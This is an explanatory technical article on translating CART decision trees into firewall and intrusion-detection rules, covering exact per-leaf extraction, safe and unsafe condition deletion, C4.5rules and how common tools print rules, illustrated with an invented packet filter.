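# Turning decision-tree classifiers into readable rules for security devices, and what the translation loses

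## Decision trees, rules and security filters

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each test compares one feature of the input with a fixed value, and the result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which assigns one class to every input that reaches it. A learning algorithm can build such a tree from records of past network traffic labelled as harmful or harmless. Firewalls and many intrusion detection systems, however, run on if-then rules that people write, read and change by hand, so using a tree on such a device requires translating it into rules. The translation can be exact, but often somebody shortens the rules, changes their order or rounds a number to suit the device, and the device then classifies some traffic differently from the tree.

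### What the devices do with rules

A firewall sits between two networks, typically an organisation's own and the internet, and forwards or drops each packet. A packet is a small unit of data with a header that gives its source, destination and protocol, among other things. The most basic firewalls are packet filters, which look at header fields and ignore the content. *Simple Firewalls* (Jhumka, 2018) treats a packet as a list of whole numbers, one per field; a source address, for instance, is a number from 0 to 2^32 − 1. A rule pairs a true-or-false expression over those numbers with a decision to accept or discard the packet, and the firewall is a sequence of such rules.

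An intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises alerts, which analysts in a security operations centre investigate. Suricata is the de facto standard among network intrusion detection systems, according to *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), a study of how people write Suricata rules. Each rule starts with a header that gives the action, the protocol and the traffic direction. Options in the body specify the strings, bytes or patterns to match and the part of the traffic that must contain them.

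Teuwen and colleagues give two rules for detecting a web server that exposes its configuration through a page called phpinfo. The rule they label suboptimal matches any request whose first line contains "/phpinfo.". Their good rule searches the server's response for "phpinfo" shortly after the start of the page title, and raises at most one alert per source in 180 seconds. A reader who knows the syntax can see the flaw in the suboptimal rule, which fires when a scanner requests the page, whether or not the server returns it.

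Operators want rules in large part because they are legible. An analyst has to decide whether an alert deserves escalation, and Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, argue that an alert without an explanation gets in the way of that decision. They are concerned with deep neural networks, where the problem is worst. A decision tree with five leaves is readable as it stands, but five hundred leaves make it hard to follow.

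Operators also want to change the rules they read. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, describes products that let administrators turn individual alert types on and off, and some that let them view and edit the detection code. The 2007 text still stands because NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

In practice, disabling rules seems to matter more than editing them. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and Zambon (2025) examined about 290,000 rule revisions at a commercial operations centre and the roughly 30 million alerts these revisions raised at two client organisations in about a year. There were 42 incidents in that period. A minority of the rules produced most of the alerts, the vast majority never fired, and the centre suppressed rules whose false alarms outweighed what they might catch. In an earlier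 study of such rulesets, Vermeer and van Eeten found that only 1.2% of alerts merited closer investigation and that most rules never change after release. Teuwen and colleagues add that centres commonly tune outside rulesets by disabling rules, but seldom rework a rule because of a false alarm.

All these figures concern rules that people wrote, and rules from a tree might fare differently. Still, they suggest that separate rules are useful in practice more because a bad one can be disabled on its own than because rules can be constantly rewritten. A bare tree doesn't allow this, because if a leaf is removed, the inputs that reach it have no decision.

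### Rules, rule sets and rule lists

A rule consists of a set of conditions and a decision, such as accept or drop. Each condition is one test, for example "destination port is at most 1023", and the rule matches an input only when all its conditions hold.

In an unordered rule set, the order of the rules has no effect. If an input matches two rules with different decisions, another method, such as a vote, has to choose between them. Tan, Steinbach and colleagues (2020), in *Data Mining Classification*, call rules mutually exclusive if every input matches at most one of them, which prevents such conflicts, and exhaustive if every input matches at least one. Their example set of five rules about animals has neither property. A turtle matches both a rule for reptiles (does not give live birth, cannot fly) and a rule for amphibians (sometimes lives in water), while a dogfish shark matches no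 rule.

An ordered rule list, or decision list, resolves both cases. The classifier tries the rules in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold, a convention called first match. If the reptile rule comes before the amphibian rule, the classifier labels the turtle a reptile. The default rule, which applies when no other rule matches, covers the shark.

Firewalls mostly follow the list model. In Jhumka's version, the earlier of two conflicting rules wins, and the last rule is a default whose condition is always true. Some products instead check every "deny" rule before any "allow" rule, so the same rule list can have different effects on different devices. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) advises blocking all traffic except what the organisation needs, which amounts to a default rule of drop. An intrusion detection system has an implicit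 default of raising no alert when no rule matches.

### How CART grows a tree

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published the CART (Classification and Regression Trees) algorithm in 1984. *ACT* (2025), which proposes a newer kind of tree, still describes CART as widely used, and the popular programming library scikit-learn implements a version of it.

The algorithm begins with all the training examples at the root. For each feature x and each candidate threshold t, it considers sending the examples with x ≤ t to the left and the rest to the right. It scores every such binary split, keeps the best one, and repeats the procedure on each half. The score rests on Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes at a node are. If p_k is the share of the node's examples that belong to class k, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* gives the impurity as

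H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k).

With two classes, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of examples in one class. It is 0 when every example belongs to one class and 0.5 when the classes are equally common. The score of a split is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by the number of examples in each. CART chooses the split with the lowest score, which is also the split that most reduces the parent's impurity.

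Suppose there are ten flows, where a flow is the traffic of one connection, counted here as a single input. Six are harmless, with destination ports 53, 80, 80, 443, 1023 and 5060, and four are harmful, with ports 1024, 4444, 6667 and 31337. The impurity of all ten is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A cut between ports 1023 and 1024 puts five harmless flows on the left, with impurity 0, and one harmless and four harmful flows on the right, with impurity 0.32, so the weighted average is 0.16. A cut between 5060 and 6667 puts six harmless and two harmful flows on the left and two harmful flows on the right, and its weighted average is 0.30. No other cut on the port has an average below 0.16, so CART cuts between 1023 and 1024.

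Any threshold between two neighbouring training values sorts the training examples in the same way, as *Quant-BnB* (2022) points out before choosing the midpoint. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) also describes the learned threshold as the average of the largest training value below the boundary and the smallest one above it. This is why the port test uses 1023.5, although port numbers are always whole. No port lies between 1023 and 1024, so the exact threshold makes no difference here. If the training data had jumped from port 443 to port 8080, the threshold would have been 4261.5, and the tree would have divided thousands of unseen ports at a point that no example supports.

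CART greedily takes the best split at each node and never goes back to check whether a worse split there would have led to a better tree. It works this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to the scikit-learn documentation, which makes an exact search impractical on all but small datasets. The same documentation says that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Retraining may therefore give an operator an entirely new set of rules, even if the traffic has hardly changed.

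Growth stops at a maximum depth, or when a node has too few examples to split. A tree that grows without much restraint starts to fit accidents of its training data, and so CART prunes it afterwards. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the subtree T that minimises

R_α(T) = R(T) + α|T|,

where R(T) is the tree's error on the training data, |T| is its number of leaves, and α is the price of a leaf. (The traditional choice for R is the misclassification rate; scikit-learn uses the weighted impurity of the leaves.) Take a branch with three leaves, and suppose that collapsing it into a single leaf raises the error of the whole tree from 1.0% to 1.4%. The collapse saves two leaves and costs 0.004, or 0.002 per leaf, so it pays whenever α exceeds 0.002. The algorithm removes the cheapest branch first and continues until every remaining branch is worth its price. To avoid overfitting, *Learning Tree-Based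 Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains, the pruning can use cross-validation, which tests each candidate on portions of the data held back from training.

Pruning changes a tree's decisions, but it is part of building the tree, so the rules have to reproduce the pruned tree. CART does not produce rule sets, unlike the related method C4.5, which also converts its trees into if-then rules. Converting a CART tree into rules therefore takes a separate step.

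### Why each leaf is a box

The shape of the leaves makes that step possible. Every condition in a CART tree on numerical features compares one feature with a threshold and keeps one side. The conditions on a path therefore confine each feature to an interval. If a path bounds a feature twice on the same side, the tighter bound applies, and if it never tests a feature, the interval is that feature's whole range. Together, the intervals form a rectangle in two dimensions and a box in three or more. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) describes the algorithm the same way, with the whole feature space as the root and each split cutting a rectangle in two along one axis.

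The boxes never overlap, because the paths to any two leaves split at some node, where one path requires the condition to hold and the other requires it to fail. The boxes also leave no gaps, because every input follows one branch at each node until it reaches a leaf.

For features without a numerical order, such as the protocol, CART can send some categories to the left and the others to the right, as *ACT* describes. The side of the box for that feature is then a set of categories instead of an interval. scikit-learn's version of CART accepts only numbers.

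### An invented packet filter

The following filter is invented, and so are its traffic counts. It uses three features, all of them integers. The destination port identifies the service that a packet is meant for, the length is the packet's size in bytes, and the rate is the source's connection rate, a count of the connections that the source has recently opened. No packet header contains the rate, so the device has to keep that count itself. A CART tree on these features looks like this:

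```
destination port <= 1023.5
|-- yes: length <= 512.5
|        |-- yes: accept            (leaf A)
|        |-- no:  rate <= 20.5
|                 |-- yes: accept   (leaf B)
|                 |-- no:  drop     (leaf C)
|-- no:  rate <= 5.5
         |-- yes: accept            (leaf D)
         |-- no:  drop              (leaf E)
```

The features are integers, so "at most 1023.5" and "at most 1023" match the same ports, and the boxes have whole-number edges. Leaf B's box covers ports from 0 to 1023, lengths from 513 upwards and rates from 0 to 20. Leaf A has no condition on the rate, so its box covers every rate.

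Now let 10,000 flows pass through the tree.

| Leaf | Port | Length | Rate | Decision | Flows | Rates within the leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | at most 1023 | at most 512 | any | accept | 6,000 | 600 flows at 6 or more |
| B | at most 1023 | 513 or more | at most 20 | accept | 2,000 | 300 flows at 6 to 20 |
| C | at most 1023 | 513 or more | 21 or more | drop | 100 | all at 21 or more |
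| D | 1024 or more | any | at most 5 | accept | 1,500 | all at 5 or less |
| E | 1024 or more | any | 6 or more | drop | 400 | 250 flows at 6 to 20 |

The tree accepts 9,500 flows (leaves A, B and D) and drops 500 (leaves C and E). Its decision on a busy source depends on the destination port. If the source has a rate of 10, the tree accepts its traffic to any low port, whatever the packet length, and drops its traffic to any high port. The last column matters because flows with rates of 6 and above may get a different decision if a translation loses or alters a condition on the rate.

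Accuracy and fidelity both measure the quality of rules derived from this tree. Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules make the same decision as the source model, here the tree, whether or not that decision is right. The source model is therefore the reference for judging the rules, or the "oracle", as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls it.

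The table lists the tree's decisions but not the true labels, which is enough to calculate fidelity but not accuracy. If 50 of the 400 flows in leaf E came from legitimate customers, the tree would wrongly drop them, and so would rules with perfect fidelity.

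## One rule per leaf: the exact translation

Rules with perfect fidelity are easy to get from a decision tree, because every leaf already amounts to a rule. The tests on the way to the leaf supply the conditions, and the leaf's class is the decision. The extraction goes like this:

1. Pick a leaf and start a rule with the leaf's class as its decision.
2. Go up to the parent node. If the path came through the "yes" branch, add the parent's test as it stands, for example "x ≤ t". If it came through the "no" branch, add the opposite, "x > t".
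3. Repeat step 2 from each node to its parent until the root.
4. For each feature, keep only the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound.
5. Do the same for every other leaf.

Rossetto (2021), in *Automatic and on-the-fly Firewalls Configuration*, uses this procedure to set up a real firewall.

Step 4 matters when a path tests one feature several times. *Plotting rpart trees with the rpart.plot package* (Milborrow, 2021) shows a tree that estimates the usable timber in a cherry tree. One of its paths tests whether the girth is below 16 and then whether it is below 12. Any girth below 12 is also below 16, so the rule needs only "girth < 12". If a path sets both a lower and an upper bound, the rule keeps both. For example, if the packet filter's tree split leaf D once more, at port 8080.5, one of the two new rules would cover ports 1024 to 8080 and need both bounds. A rule therefore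 has at most two conditions per numerical feature, however long the path, so twenty tests on port, length and rate shrink to six conditions or fewer.

The filter's tree never tests a feature twice on the same path, so step 4 changes nothing there. The five leaves give five rules with 12 conditions:

```
A: port <= 1023, length <= 512               -> accept
B: port <= 1023, length >= 513, rate <= 20   -> accept
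C: port <= 1023, length >= 513, rate >= 21   -> drop
D: port >= 1024, rate <= 5                   -> accept
E: port >= 1024, rate >= 6                   -> drop
```

### Why any order works

Each rule matches exactly the inputs that the tree sends to its leaf. An input that meets all the conditions of rule B follows B's path at every test, starting from the root, so it reaches leaf B. Conversely, an input that reaches leaf B has followed that path at every test, so it meets all the conditions of the rule. Merging bounds doesn't change this, because the merged conditions hold for exactly the same inputs as the original ones.

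The rules therefore inherit the layout of the leaves' boxes, which neither overlap nor leave gaps, and every input matches exactly one rule.

With only five rules, it is easy to check by hand that no two overlap. The port separates A, B and C from D and E, which rules out overlap in six of the ten pairs. The length separates A from B and from C, and the rate separates B from C and D from E.

Only one rule matches any given input, so a device can try the rules in any order. All 120 orders of the five rules give the same decisions as the tree. The decisions also stay the same in a product that checks every "deny" rule before any "allow" rule, and in an unordered rule set. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) explain in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that when a rule set has one rule per path, the default rule is never used and there are no ties to break. A random forest,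 which combines the outputs of many trees, lacks this property because an input matches one rule from each tree, and those rules can disagree.

The guarantee applies to the whole rule set as extracted, and a single edit can break it. Suppose an operator finds rule E too strict and raises its bound from 6 to 11. High-port traffic with a rate between 6 and 10 then matches no rule. If the operator lowers the bound to 4 instead, rules D and E both match at rates 4 and 5, so their order matters. The proof also assumes that each input has a value for every feature tested. If a value is missing, the result depends on the device.

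### Writing out one class

With two classes, half of the work is unnecessary. The rules for one class can stand alone if a default rule assigns everything else to the other class. The filter's drop rules make the shorter version:

```
C: port <= 1023, length >= 513, rate >= 21   -> drop
E: port >= 1024, rate >= 6                   -> drop
default                                      -> accept
```

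This list has five conditions instead of 12 and is just as exact. A flow matches C or E exactly when the tree drops it, and the default accepts the rest. C and E can go in either order, but the default has to come last. Rules A, B and D followed by a default of drop are also exact, but they have seven conditions.

*Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) uses the same construction to prove that decision lists can express any decision tree. Each leaf with the value 1 becomes a conjunction, which forms one line of the list, and the list ends with a default of 0. Rivest's trees test only true-or-false variables, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

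The drop list suits an intrusion detection system, where C and E become alerts and other traffic raises none. A firewall that follows the usual advice to block whatever it doesn't explicitly permit needs the accept list, even though it's longer here. With the drop list, an operator can let E's 400 flows through by disabling that rule. The accept list has no rule E to disable, so the operator has to write a new rule to permit those flows.

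The default offers no special protection against traffic unlike anything in the training data. The outermost leaves of a tree have no outer limit, so their boxes extend to values far from any training example, and the decision stays the same throughout each box. scikit-learn's documentation warns for this reason that trees extrapolate poorly. Suppose no training flow had a rate above 300, and a source with a rate of 5,000 sends a 200-byte packet to port 80. The tree accepts the packet at leaf A, whose conditions don't include the rate. Rule A accepts it in both the full set and the accept list, so the accept list's default of drop doesn't apply. In the drop list, no rule matches, and the default accepts the packet.

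All three forms therefore agree with the tree outside the training range, as long as nobody adds bounds to the open-ended conditions. Suppose someone rewrites the condition in E as "rate 6 to 300" because those are the rates in the data. A flow to port 8080 with a rate of 5,000, which the tree drops, now matches no rule in the full set, so the device applies its own default. The drop list accepts the flow. The accept list still drops it because E was never in that list.

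### Why the rules multiply

The translation produces exactly one rule for each leaf. A binary tree always has one more leaf than it has tests, so the filter's four tests give five rules.

The number of conditions grows faster because each test appears in the rule of every leaf below it. The port test appears in all five rules, the length test in three, and each of the rate tests in two, which gives the 12 conditions. A tree in which every path has ten tests contains 1,023 tests, but its 1,024 rules have 10,240 conditions before any bounds are merged.

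Some of this bulk comes from the tree itself. Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, describes what is now known as the replication problem with a function of five true-or-false attributes. Translated into filter terms, it drops a flow if x1 and x2 both hold, or if x3, x4 and x5 all hold. Two rules with five conditions and a default of accept express this completely. The smallest tree for it tests x1 and then x2, and drops the flow if both hold. If x1 fails, the tree has to test x3, x4 and x5. If x1 holds and x2 fails, it has to test x3, x4 and x5 again, in a second copy of the same subtree. That makes eight tests and nine leaves, three of which drop the flow:

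```
x1, x2                      -> drop
x1, not x2, x3, x4, x5      -> drop
not x1, x3, x4, x5          -> drop
```

So even the one-class form has 11 conditions where five would do. The two short rules overlap when all five attributes hold, which is harmless because both have the same action, drop. The leaves of a tree can't overlap. This makes the order of the rules irrelevant, but it also means the tree has to split the second rule into pieces, one for each way the first can fail, and repeat the second rule's tests in each piece. The repetition grows as alternatives are added. A third alternative with four attributes of its own would need six copies of its tests in a tree built the same way.

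Copies also cause trouble during learning. They scatter the examples of one pattern over several branches, and Pagallo notes that the algorithm then needs many more examples to avoid picking wrong tests or stopping too early. CART fits each copy to different examples, so the copies in a real tree may have different thresholds. Someone reading the rules could easily miss that they describe one pattern.

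Pagallo's remedy is a program called FRINGE, which lets the tree test combinations such as "x1 and x2" in a single node. On one target with ten alternatives, its final tree had exactly ten tests. But path extraction is harder with such trees, because the "no" branch of "x1 and x2" means that at least one of the two fails, and a conjunction of single tests can't express that.

Frank and Witten, in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*, say that most rule sets with one rule per path can be shortened dramatically without losing predictive accuracy, and they attribute the excess length to replicated subtrees. Depending on how the rules are shortened, they may still classify some inputs differently from the tree, even if their accuracy is the same.

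### What the exact rules leave out

The rules reproduce every decision of the tree, but they omit the number of training examples that reached each leaf and the share of each class among them. A trained tree stores both figures, as scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* shows, and uses the share as the leaf's probability for that class. A rule that ends in "accept" is the same whether three harmless training examples reached its leaf or three thousand, although an operator would have good reason to trust it more in the second case.

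Losing the probabilities matters in practice when somebody wants a stricter or more lenient filter. According to scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a two-class model predicts the positive class when its probability exceeds 0.5, and users can change that cutoff after training. In the documentation's insurance example, which uses a different kind of model, the best cutoff is around 0.02.

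Suppose 30% of the training examples in leaf B were harmful, compared with 5% in leaves A and D. With a cutoff of 0.5, the tree accepts all three. If the operator lowers the cutoff to 0.25, the tree drops the flows in leaf B, which are 2,000 of the 10,000. The rules still accept those flows, and their text doesn't show that B was the least certain of the three leaves.

Keeping the share next to each rule would solve this, because a new cutoff changes the decisions of whole leaves without moving the edges of their boxes. The operator would only have to change "accept" to "drop" in rule B. With the drop list, the operator would have to go back to the tree for B's conditions, which the list doesn't include.

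The translation also loses the nesting of the tests. The tree needs two tests to drop a flow to port 4444 with a rate of 10, while a device that runs the five rules in order, and abandons a rule at its first failed condition, needs seven. It is also not always possible to rebuild the tree from its rules. A tree that splits on the port and then splits both halves at the same rate gives the same four rules as a tree that splits on the rate first and then splits both halves at the same port value, so those rules don't show which test CART chose first as the most informative.

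### What common tools print

Software varies widely in how much of this it keeps. scikit-learn's *export_text* prints the tree as indented tests, much like the diagram of the packet filter, and leaves the reader or a script to follow the paths. By default it prints only the first ten levels, marks the branches it cuts off, and rounds thresholds to two decimals. It includes class counts only on request. The stored tree has the full thresholds, such as 0.800000011920929 in scikit-learn's example about iris flowers, which the text output would shorten to 0.80. A script that needs the exact rules should therefore read the stored values.

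Two functions print rules from trees built with rpart, a package for the statistics language R. Williams, in *Rules from Decision Tree*, applies one of them, asRules, to a tree that predicts rain. Each rule comes with its class, its number of training cases and its probability. The rule for the most humid afternoons predicts rain with a probability of 0.77, based on 14,400 cases. It requires a humidity of at least 71.5 and also of at least 82.5, so asRules evidently does not merge bounds. The function can also list rules for only the classes the user selects, which gives the one-class form without its default.

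The other function, rpart.rules, does merge them. Togaware's *Rules Using Rpart Plot* shows its output for the same tree, where the most humid afternoons have the single condition "humidity >= 83". The middle range is written as "72 to 83", which includes 72 and excludes 83. Copying this range into a device whose ranges include both ends creates an overlap at 83 that the tree doesn't have. The function sorts the rules by probability, and R Documentation's *Print an rpart model as a set of rules* adds that it puts the features that appear in the most rules first. Neither ordering affects a decision. The function leaves out the share of training cases behind each rule unless the user asks for it.

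KNIME's *Decision Tree to Ruleset*, a component of a graphical data analysis program, keeps the most information from the tree. Its table lists each rule's confidence and weight, and optionally how many records matched the rule and how many of those it classified correctly. It also exports the rules in PMML, a file format for exchanging predictive models. The exported file specifies that the first matching rule applies, although according to the documentation the rules are independent and can go in any order. The component ignores the tree's instructions for missing values, so the exported rules may classify inputs with missing values differently from the tree.

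## Shortening the rules

The five exact rules for the packet filter contain 12 conditions, and three of these are unnecessary. Rule C, for example, drops traffic when the port is at most 1023, the length is at least 513 and the rate is at least 21. Without its port test, the rule would also match long packets to high ports at rates of 21 and above. Rule E already drops all of those, so removing the test wouldn't change the filter's decisions.

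Other deletions do change decisions. Some well-known methods include such deletions by design, because the shorter rules often match the true labels better than the tree does.

### Conditions that can go safely

A condition is locally redundant if the other conditions in its rule imply it. For example, "girth < 12" makes "girth < 16" redundant. Merging the bounds during extraction removes such redundancy. Sometimes the implication depends on a fact about the data. A rule that requires a certain TCP flag doesn't need to test whether the protocol is TCP, because only TCP packets have such flags.

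Deleting a globally redundant condition makes its rule match more inputs but doesn't change the rule set's decisions, because other rules with the same decision already match the added inputs. The port test in rule C is an example.

Siala and colleagues turn both definitions into questions for a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Let L be the conditions of a rule, l the condition in question, and K a formula for the known facts about valid inputs. The condition is locally redundant if no input satisfies

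K ∧ (L without l) ∧ not l.

If some input does satisfy it, let L₁ to L_z be the conditions of the other rules with the same decision. The condition is globally redundant if no input satisfies

K ∧ (L without l) ∧ not l ∧ not L₁ ∧ … ∧ not L_z.

These two tests find every redundant condition. Deleting condition l makes the rule also match the inputs that meet its other conditions but fail l. The deletion is harmless exactly when there are no such inputs or other rules with the same decision match them all.

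For the port test in C, the solver searches for an input with a port of at least 1024, a length of at least 513 and a rate of at least 21 that rule E doesn't match. None exists, so the test can be removed. For the port test in A, it searches for a short packet to a high port that neither B nor D matches, and finds a 200-byte packet to port 8080 at a rate of 10. Without its port test, rule A would accept this packet, which the tree drops, so the test has to stay.

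None of the 12 conditions is locally redundant, and three are globally redundant:

| Deleted condition | Inputs that the rule now also matches | Rules that already cover them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port test in C | high port, length 513 or more, rate 21 or more | E |
| Length test in B | low port, length at most 512, rate at most 20 | A |
| Port test in D | low port, rate at most 5 | A and B together |

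That leaves nine conditions:

```
A: port <= 1023, length <= 512   -> accept
B: port <= 1023, rate <= 20      -> accept
C: length >= 513, rate >= 21     -> drop
D: rate <= 5                     -> accept
E: port >= 1024, rate >= 6       -> drop
```

Some of these rules overlap, but the overlapping rules don't conflict, so they still work in any order. The one-class versions also shrink, with the drop list going from five conditions to four and the accept list from seven to five.

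All three conditions can be deleted together because they are in different rules. Deleting a condition only widens a rule, so it can't uncover inputs that another deletion relies on. Within a single rule, deletions can interfere. Take a filter that drops a flow if x1 or x2 holds, with the rules "x1, x2", "x1, not x2" and "not x1, x2", all leading to drop. Deleting either condition from "x1, x2 → drop" doesn't change what the filter does, but deleting both makes it drop everything. A program therefore has to delete one condition at a time and test again, and Siala and colleagues note that a different order of deletion can produce a different rule set.

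Shortening a tree's rules doesn't require a solver. According to *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), a condition can be removed from a rule if the remaining ones still contradict every path to the opposite class. Rule C doesn't need its port test because it still contradicts A on length, and B and D on rate. The tree's leaves cover every input, so an input that matches no rule of the opposite class must match one of the same class. Checking for these contradictions takes time that grows with the square of the tree's size. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) develop the idea further in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, and Siala and colleagues credit them with showing that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation its decision needs.

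Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance-Aware Rule*, give an even simpler test that uses only the shape of the tree. If one side of a split is a leaf, the rule for any leaf of the same class on the other side can drop that split's condition. An input that fails the deleted condition would have ended at the neighbouring leaf, which has the same class. They also prove that a rule can drop all such conditions at once, so the deletions don't interfere with each other. In the filter, this test finds the length condition in B, because leaf A is on the other side of that split. It misses the port conditions in C and D, since neither side of the port split is a leaf.

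Even a safe deletion can cause problems when somebody edits the rules later. Disabling rule E in the shortened drop list may no longer let through all 400 of its flows, because rule C has lost its port test and still drops those with long packets and rates of 21 and above, possibly as many as 150. The class shares also no longer match the rules. If 30% of the training examples in leaf B were harmful, that figure described only long packets, but the shortened rule B also matches most of leaf A. An operator who changes rule B from "accept" to "drop" to be stricter would now bring it into conflict with A.

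### Redundancy and conflict in common tools

Siala and colleagues measured how often these problems occur in practice. For decision trees they used scikit-learn and Interpretable AI (IAI), a commercial package that optimises the whole tree instead of choosing one split at a time. They also tested two programs that learn rules directly, Orange and Boomer. The data for the trees and for Orange came from the public UCI dataset repository, and each dataset had at least 100 examples and at least 20 per class. Boomer ran on the datasets that its developers distribute with it. They allowed one hour of computing time per rule set.

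Of the 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, 175 finished in time, and all of them had at least one globally redundant condition. On average, a third of their conditions were globally redundant. Locally redundant conditions also appeared in 123 trees, where they made up 7% of all conditions. With IAI, 135 of 177 trees had globally redundant conditions, at an average of 10%.

Siala and colleagues take the difference as a sign that optimal trees tend to be less redundant. The difference may also be related to tree size. The IAI trees averaged 17 leaves and the scikit-learn trees 35, and the search for good settings allowed scikit-learn trees to grow deeper.

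Trees that predict numbers instead of classes had almost no global redundancy. This is expected, because by definition a condition can be globally redundant only if another rule has the same decision, and two leaves seldom predict exactly the same number. A filter, by contrast, has only two decisions for all its leaves.

The solver found a third of the conditions redundant when it tested each one against the complete rules. Some of these are probably redundant only while another remains, like x1 and x2 above, so fewer than a third could be removed together. In experiments by Hong and colleagues on other datasets, the exact path comparison removed about 11% of the conditions from CART trees with at most six levels of tests.

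Unlike the leaves of a tree, directly learned rules can conflict. To find conflicts, Siala and colleagues took every pair of rules with different decisions and used the solver to look for an input that matches both. Such an input existed for about 50% of the pairs from Orange and 99% of those from Boomer. These percentages don't measure how many inputs are affected, because a pair counts even if its rules overlap only where real data never occurs. Still, with so many conflicting pairs, a person can't rely on a single matching rule to learn the decision.

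Boomer's rules have to overlap because it uses boosting, which builds a strong classifier by adding up many weak rules, each correcting errors that the others leave. Siala and colleagues call the result expected, but object that it makes decisions harder to explain, since finding a minimal reason for a decision becomes computationally hard when many rules contribute to it. Security devices raise a more practical problem. A firewall that applies the first matching rule can't add up votes, so copying boosted rules into it would produce a different classifier.

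Anchors, a method that explains single predictions of any model with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for the prediction, also produced conflicts. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, 0.25% to 9.4% of the pairs of explanations with different predictions conflicted. More accurate models mostly had lower rates.

### A deletion that lets 250 flows through

After the safe deletions, rule B accepts traffic if the port is at most 1023 and the rate is at most 20. The port test has already gone from C and D, and somebody tidying up the rules might think B can do without it as well. The rule would then be:

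```
rate <= 20   -> accept
```

This rule matches 250 flows in leaf E, which go to ports 1024 and above from sources with rates between 6 and 20. The tree drops these flows. In an accept list with a default of drop, the shortened rule lets all 250 through, because the list has no drop rules to block them. In the full set, it conflicts with the rule for leaf E, and the outcome depends on which comes first. The filter still drops the other 150 flows in leaf E, because their sources have rates of 21 or more.

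The solver would have caught the mistake by searching for an input with a high port and a rate of at most 20 that neither A nor D matches. Port 8080 with a rate of 10 is such an input.

The shorter rule departs from the tree on all 250 flows, but this doesn't necessarily make the filter worse. If more than 125 of those flows were in fact harmless, the rule would label more traffic correctly than the tree does.

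### How C4.5rules shortens a tree

The most influential method for shortening rules uses the labels of the training cases. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) proposed using these cases again after building the tree, first to generalise each rule and then to refine the whole collection. He reported that the resulting rules were usually both simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. The method became C4.5rules, a companion program to the tree learner C4.5.

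It starts from the tree before pruning and goes through these steps, as Frank and Witten describe them:

1. Write one rule for each leaf, and greedily delete conditions from each rule separately to minimise its estimated error.
2. For each class, choose a good subset of its rules.
3. Rank the classes, so that all the rules for one class come before all the rules for the next, and choose a default class.
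4. Delete further rules from the complete list, one at a time, as long as this reduces the error on the training data.

The deletion in step 1 depends on how the program estimates error. The error rate on the training cases would be a poor guide, because a rule that matches three cases and gets them all right has an error rate of zero and might still be worthless. C4.5 uses a pessimistic estimate instead. Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining*, a survey whose many authors include Quinlan, define it as the upper limit of a binomial probability at a confidence level that is 25% by default. If a rule makes E errors on N cases, the estimate is the error rate p at which a result as good as E errors or fewer would have a probability of only 25%:

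P(at most E errors in N cases, given p) = 0.25.

With no errors, this reduces to (1 − p)^N = 0.25, which gives p = 1 − 0.25^(1/N). So p is about 13% for ten cases and 37% for three. The University of Regina's *Factors Affecting Golf*, a worked example for C4.5, includes the rule "don't play if it is sunny and the humidity is above 75." The rule matches three training cases and classifies all of them correctly, and the program gives its accuracy as 63%.

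Suppose a rule matches ten cases without error, and deleting one condition widens it to 40 cases with two errors. The observed error rate rises from 0% to 5%, but the pessimistic estimate falls from about 13% to about 9.6%, because 40 cases are much stronger evidence than ten. C4.5rules therefore ranks the wider rule higher. The program tries deleting each condition in turn, removes the one whose deletion gives the lowest estimate, and repeats until no deletion helps.

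The University of Regina's *A guide to the verbose output of the C4.5 production rule generator* gives a different formula, (E + 1)/(N + 2). The result is 8.3% for the narrow rule and 7.1% for the wide one, so the wide rule still has the lower estimated error. In that version, deleting a condition must also increase the rule's information gain, a measure of how well the rule separates the classes. The program then discards any rule that duplicates an earlier one or has an estimated error above 50%. According to the university's manual page *c4.5rules*, users can change the confidence level and add a significance test to prune conditions that are probably irrelevant.

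When a rule matches many flows, the pessimistic estimate is almost the same as the observed error rate, so the observed rate is enough to show what the method would do with the port test in B. The rule "port at most 1023, rate at most 20" matches at least 7,400 of the 10,000 flows. Without the port test, it also matches 1,500 flows from leaf D and 250 from leaf E. If these flows were the training data, deleting the port test would lower the estimate whenever harmful flows were clearly rarer among the 1,750 added flows than among those the rule already matched. The calculation ignores the tree's decisions on the added flows.

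Step 2 chooses the subset of rules by the minimum description length principle. The best subset is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down together with its exceptions, the training cases it gets wrong. A rule is worth including if it saves more bits on the exceptions than it takes to write down. The verbose-output guide has a simpler procedure that adds and removes rules according to the number of misclassified cases.

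The shortened rules overlap and often disagree, so they need to be ranked. The guide puts first the class whose rules match the fewest cases from other classes (false positives). The default is the class with the most training cases that no rule matches. Each case is then classified by the first rule in the list that it matches, or by the default if it matches none. C5.0, the commercial successor from 1997, dropped the ranking and lets all matching rules vote. Wu and colleagues write that this improved both accuracy and interpretability.

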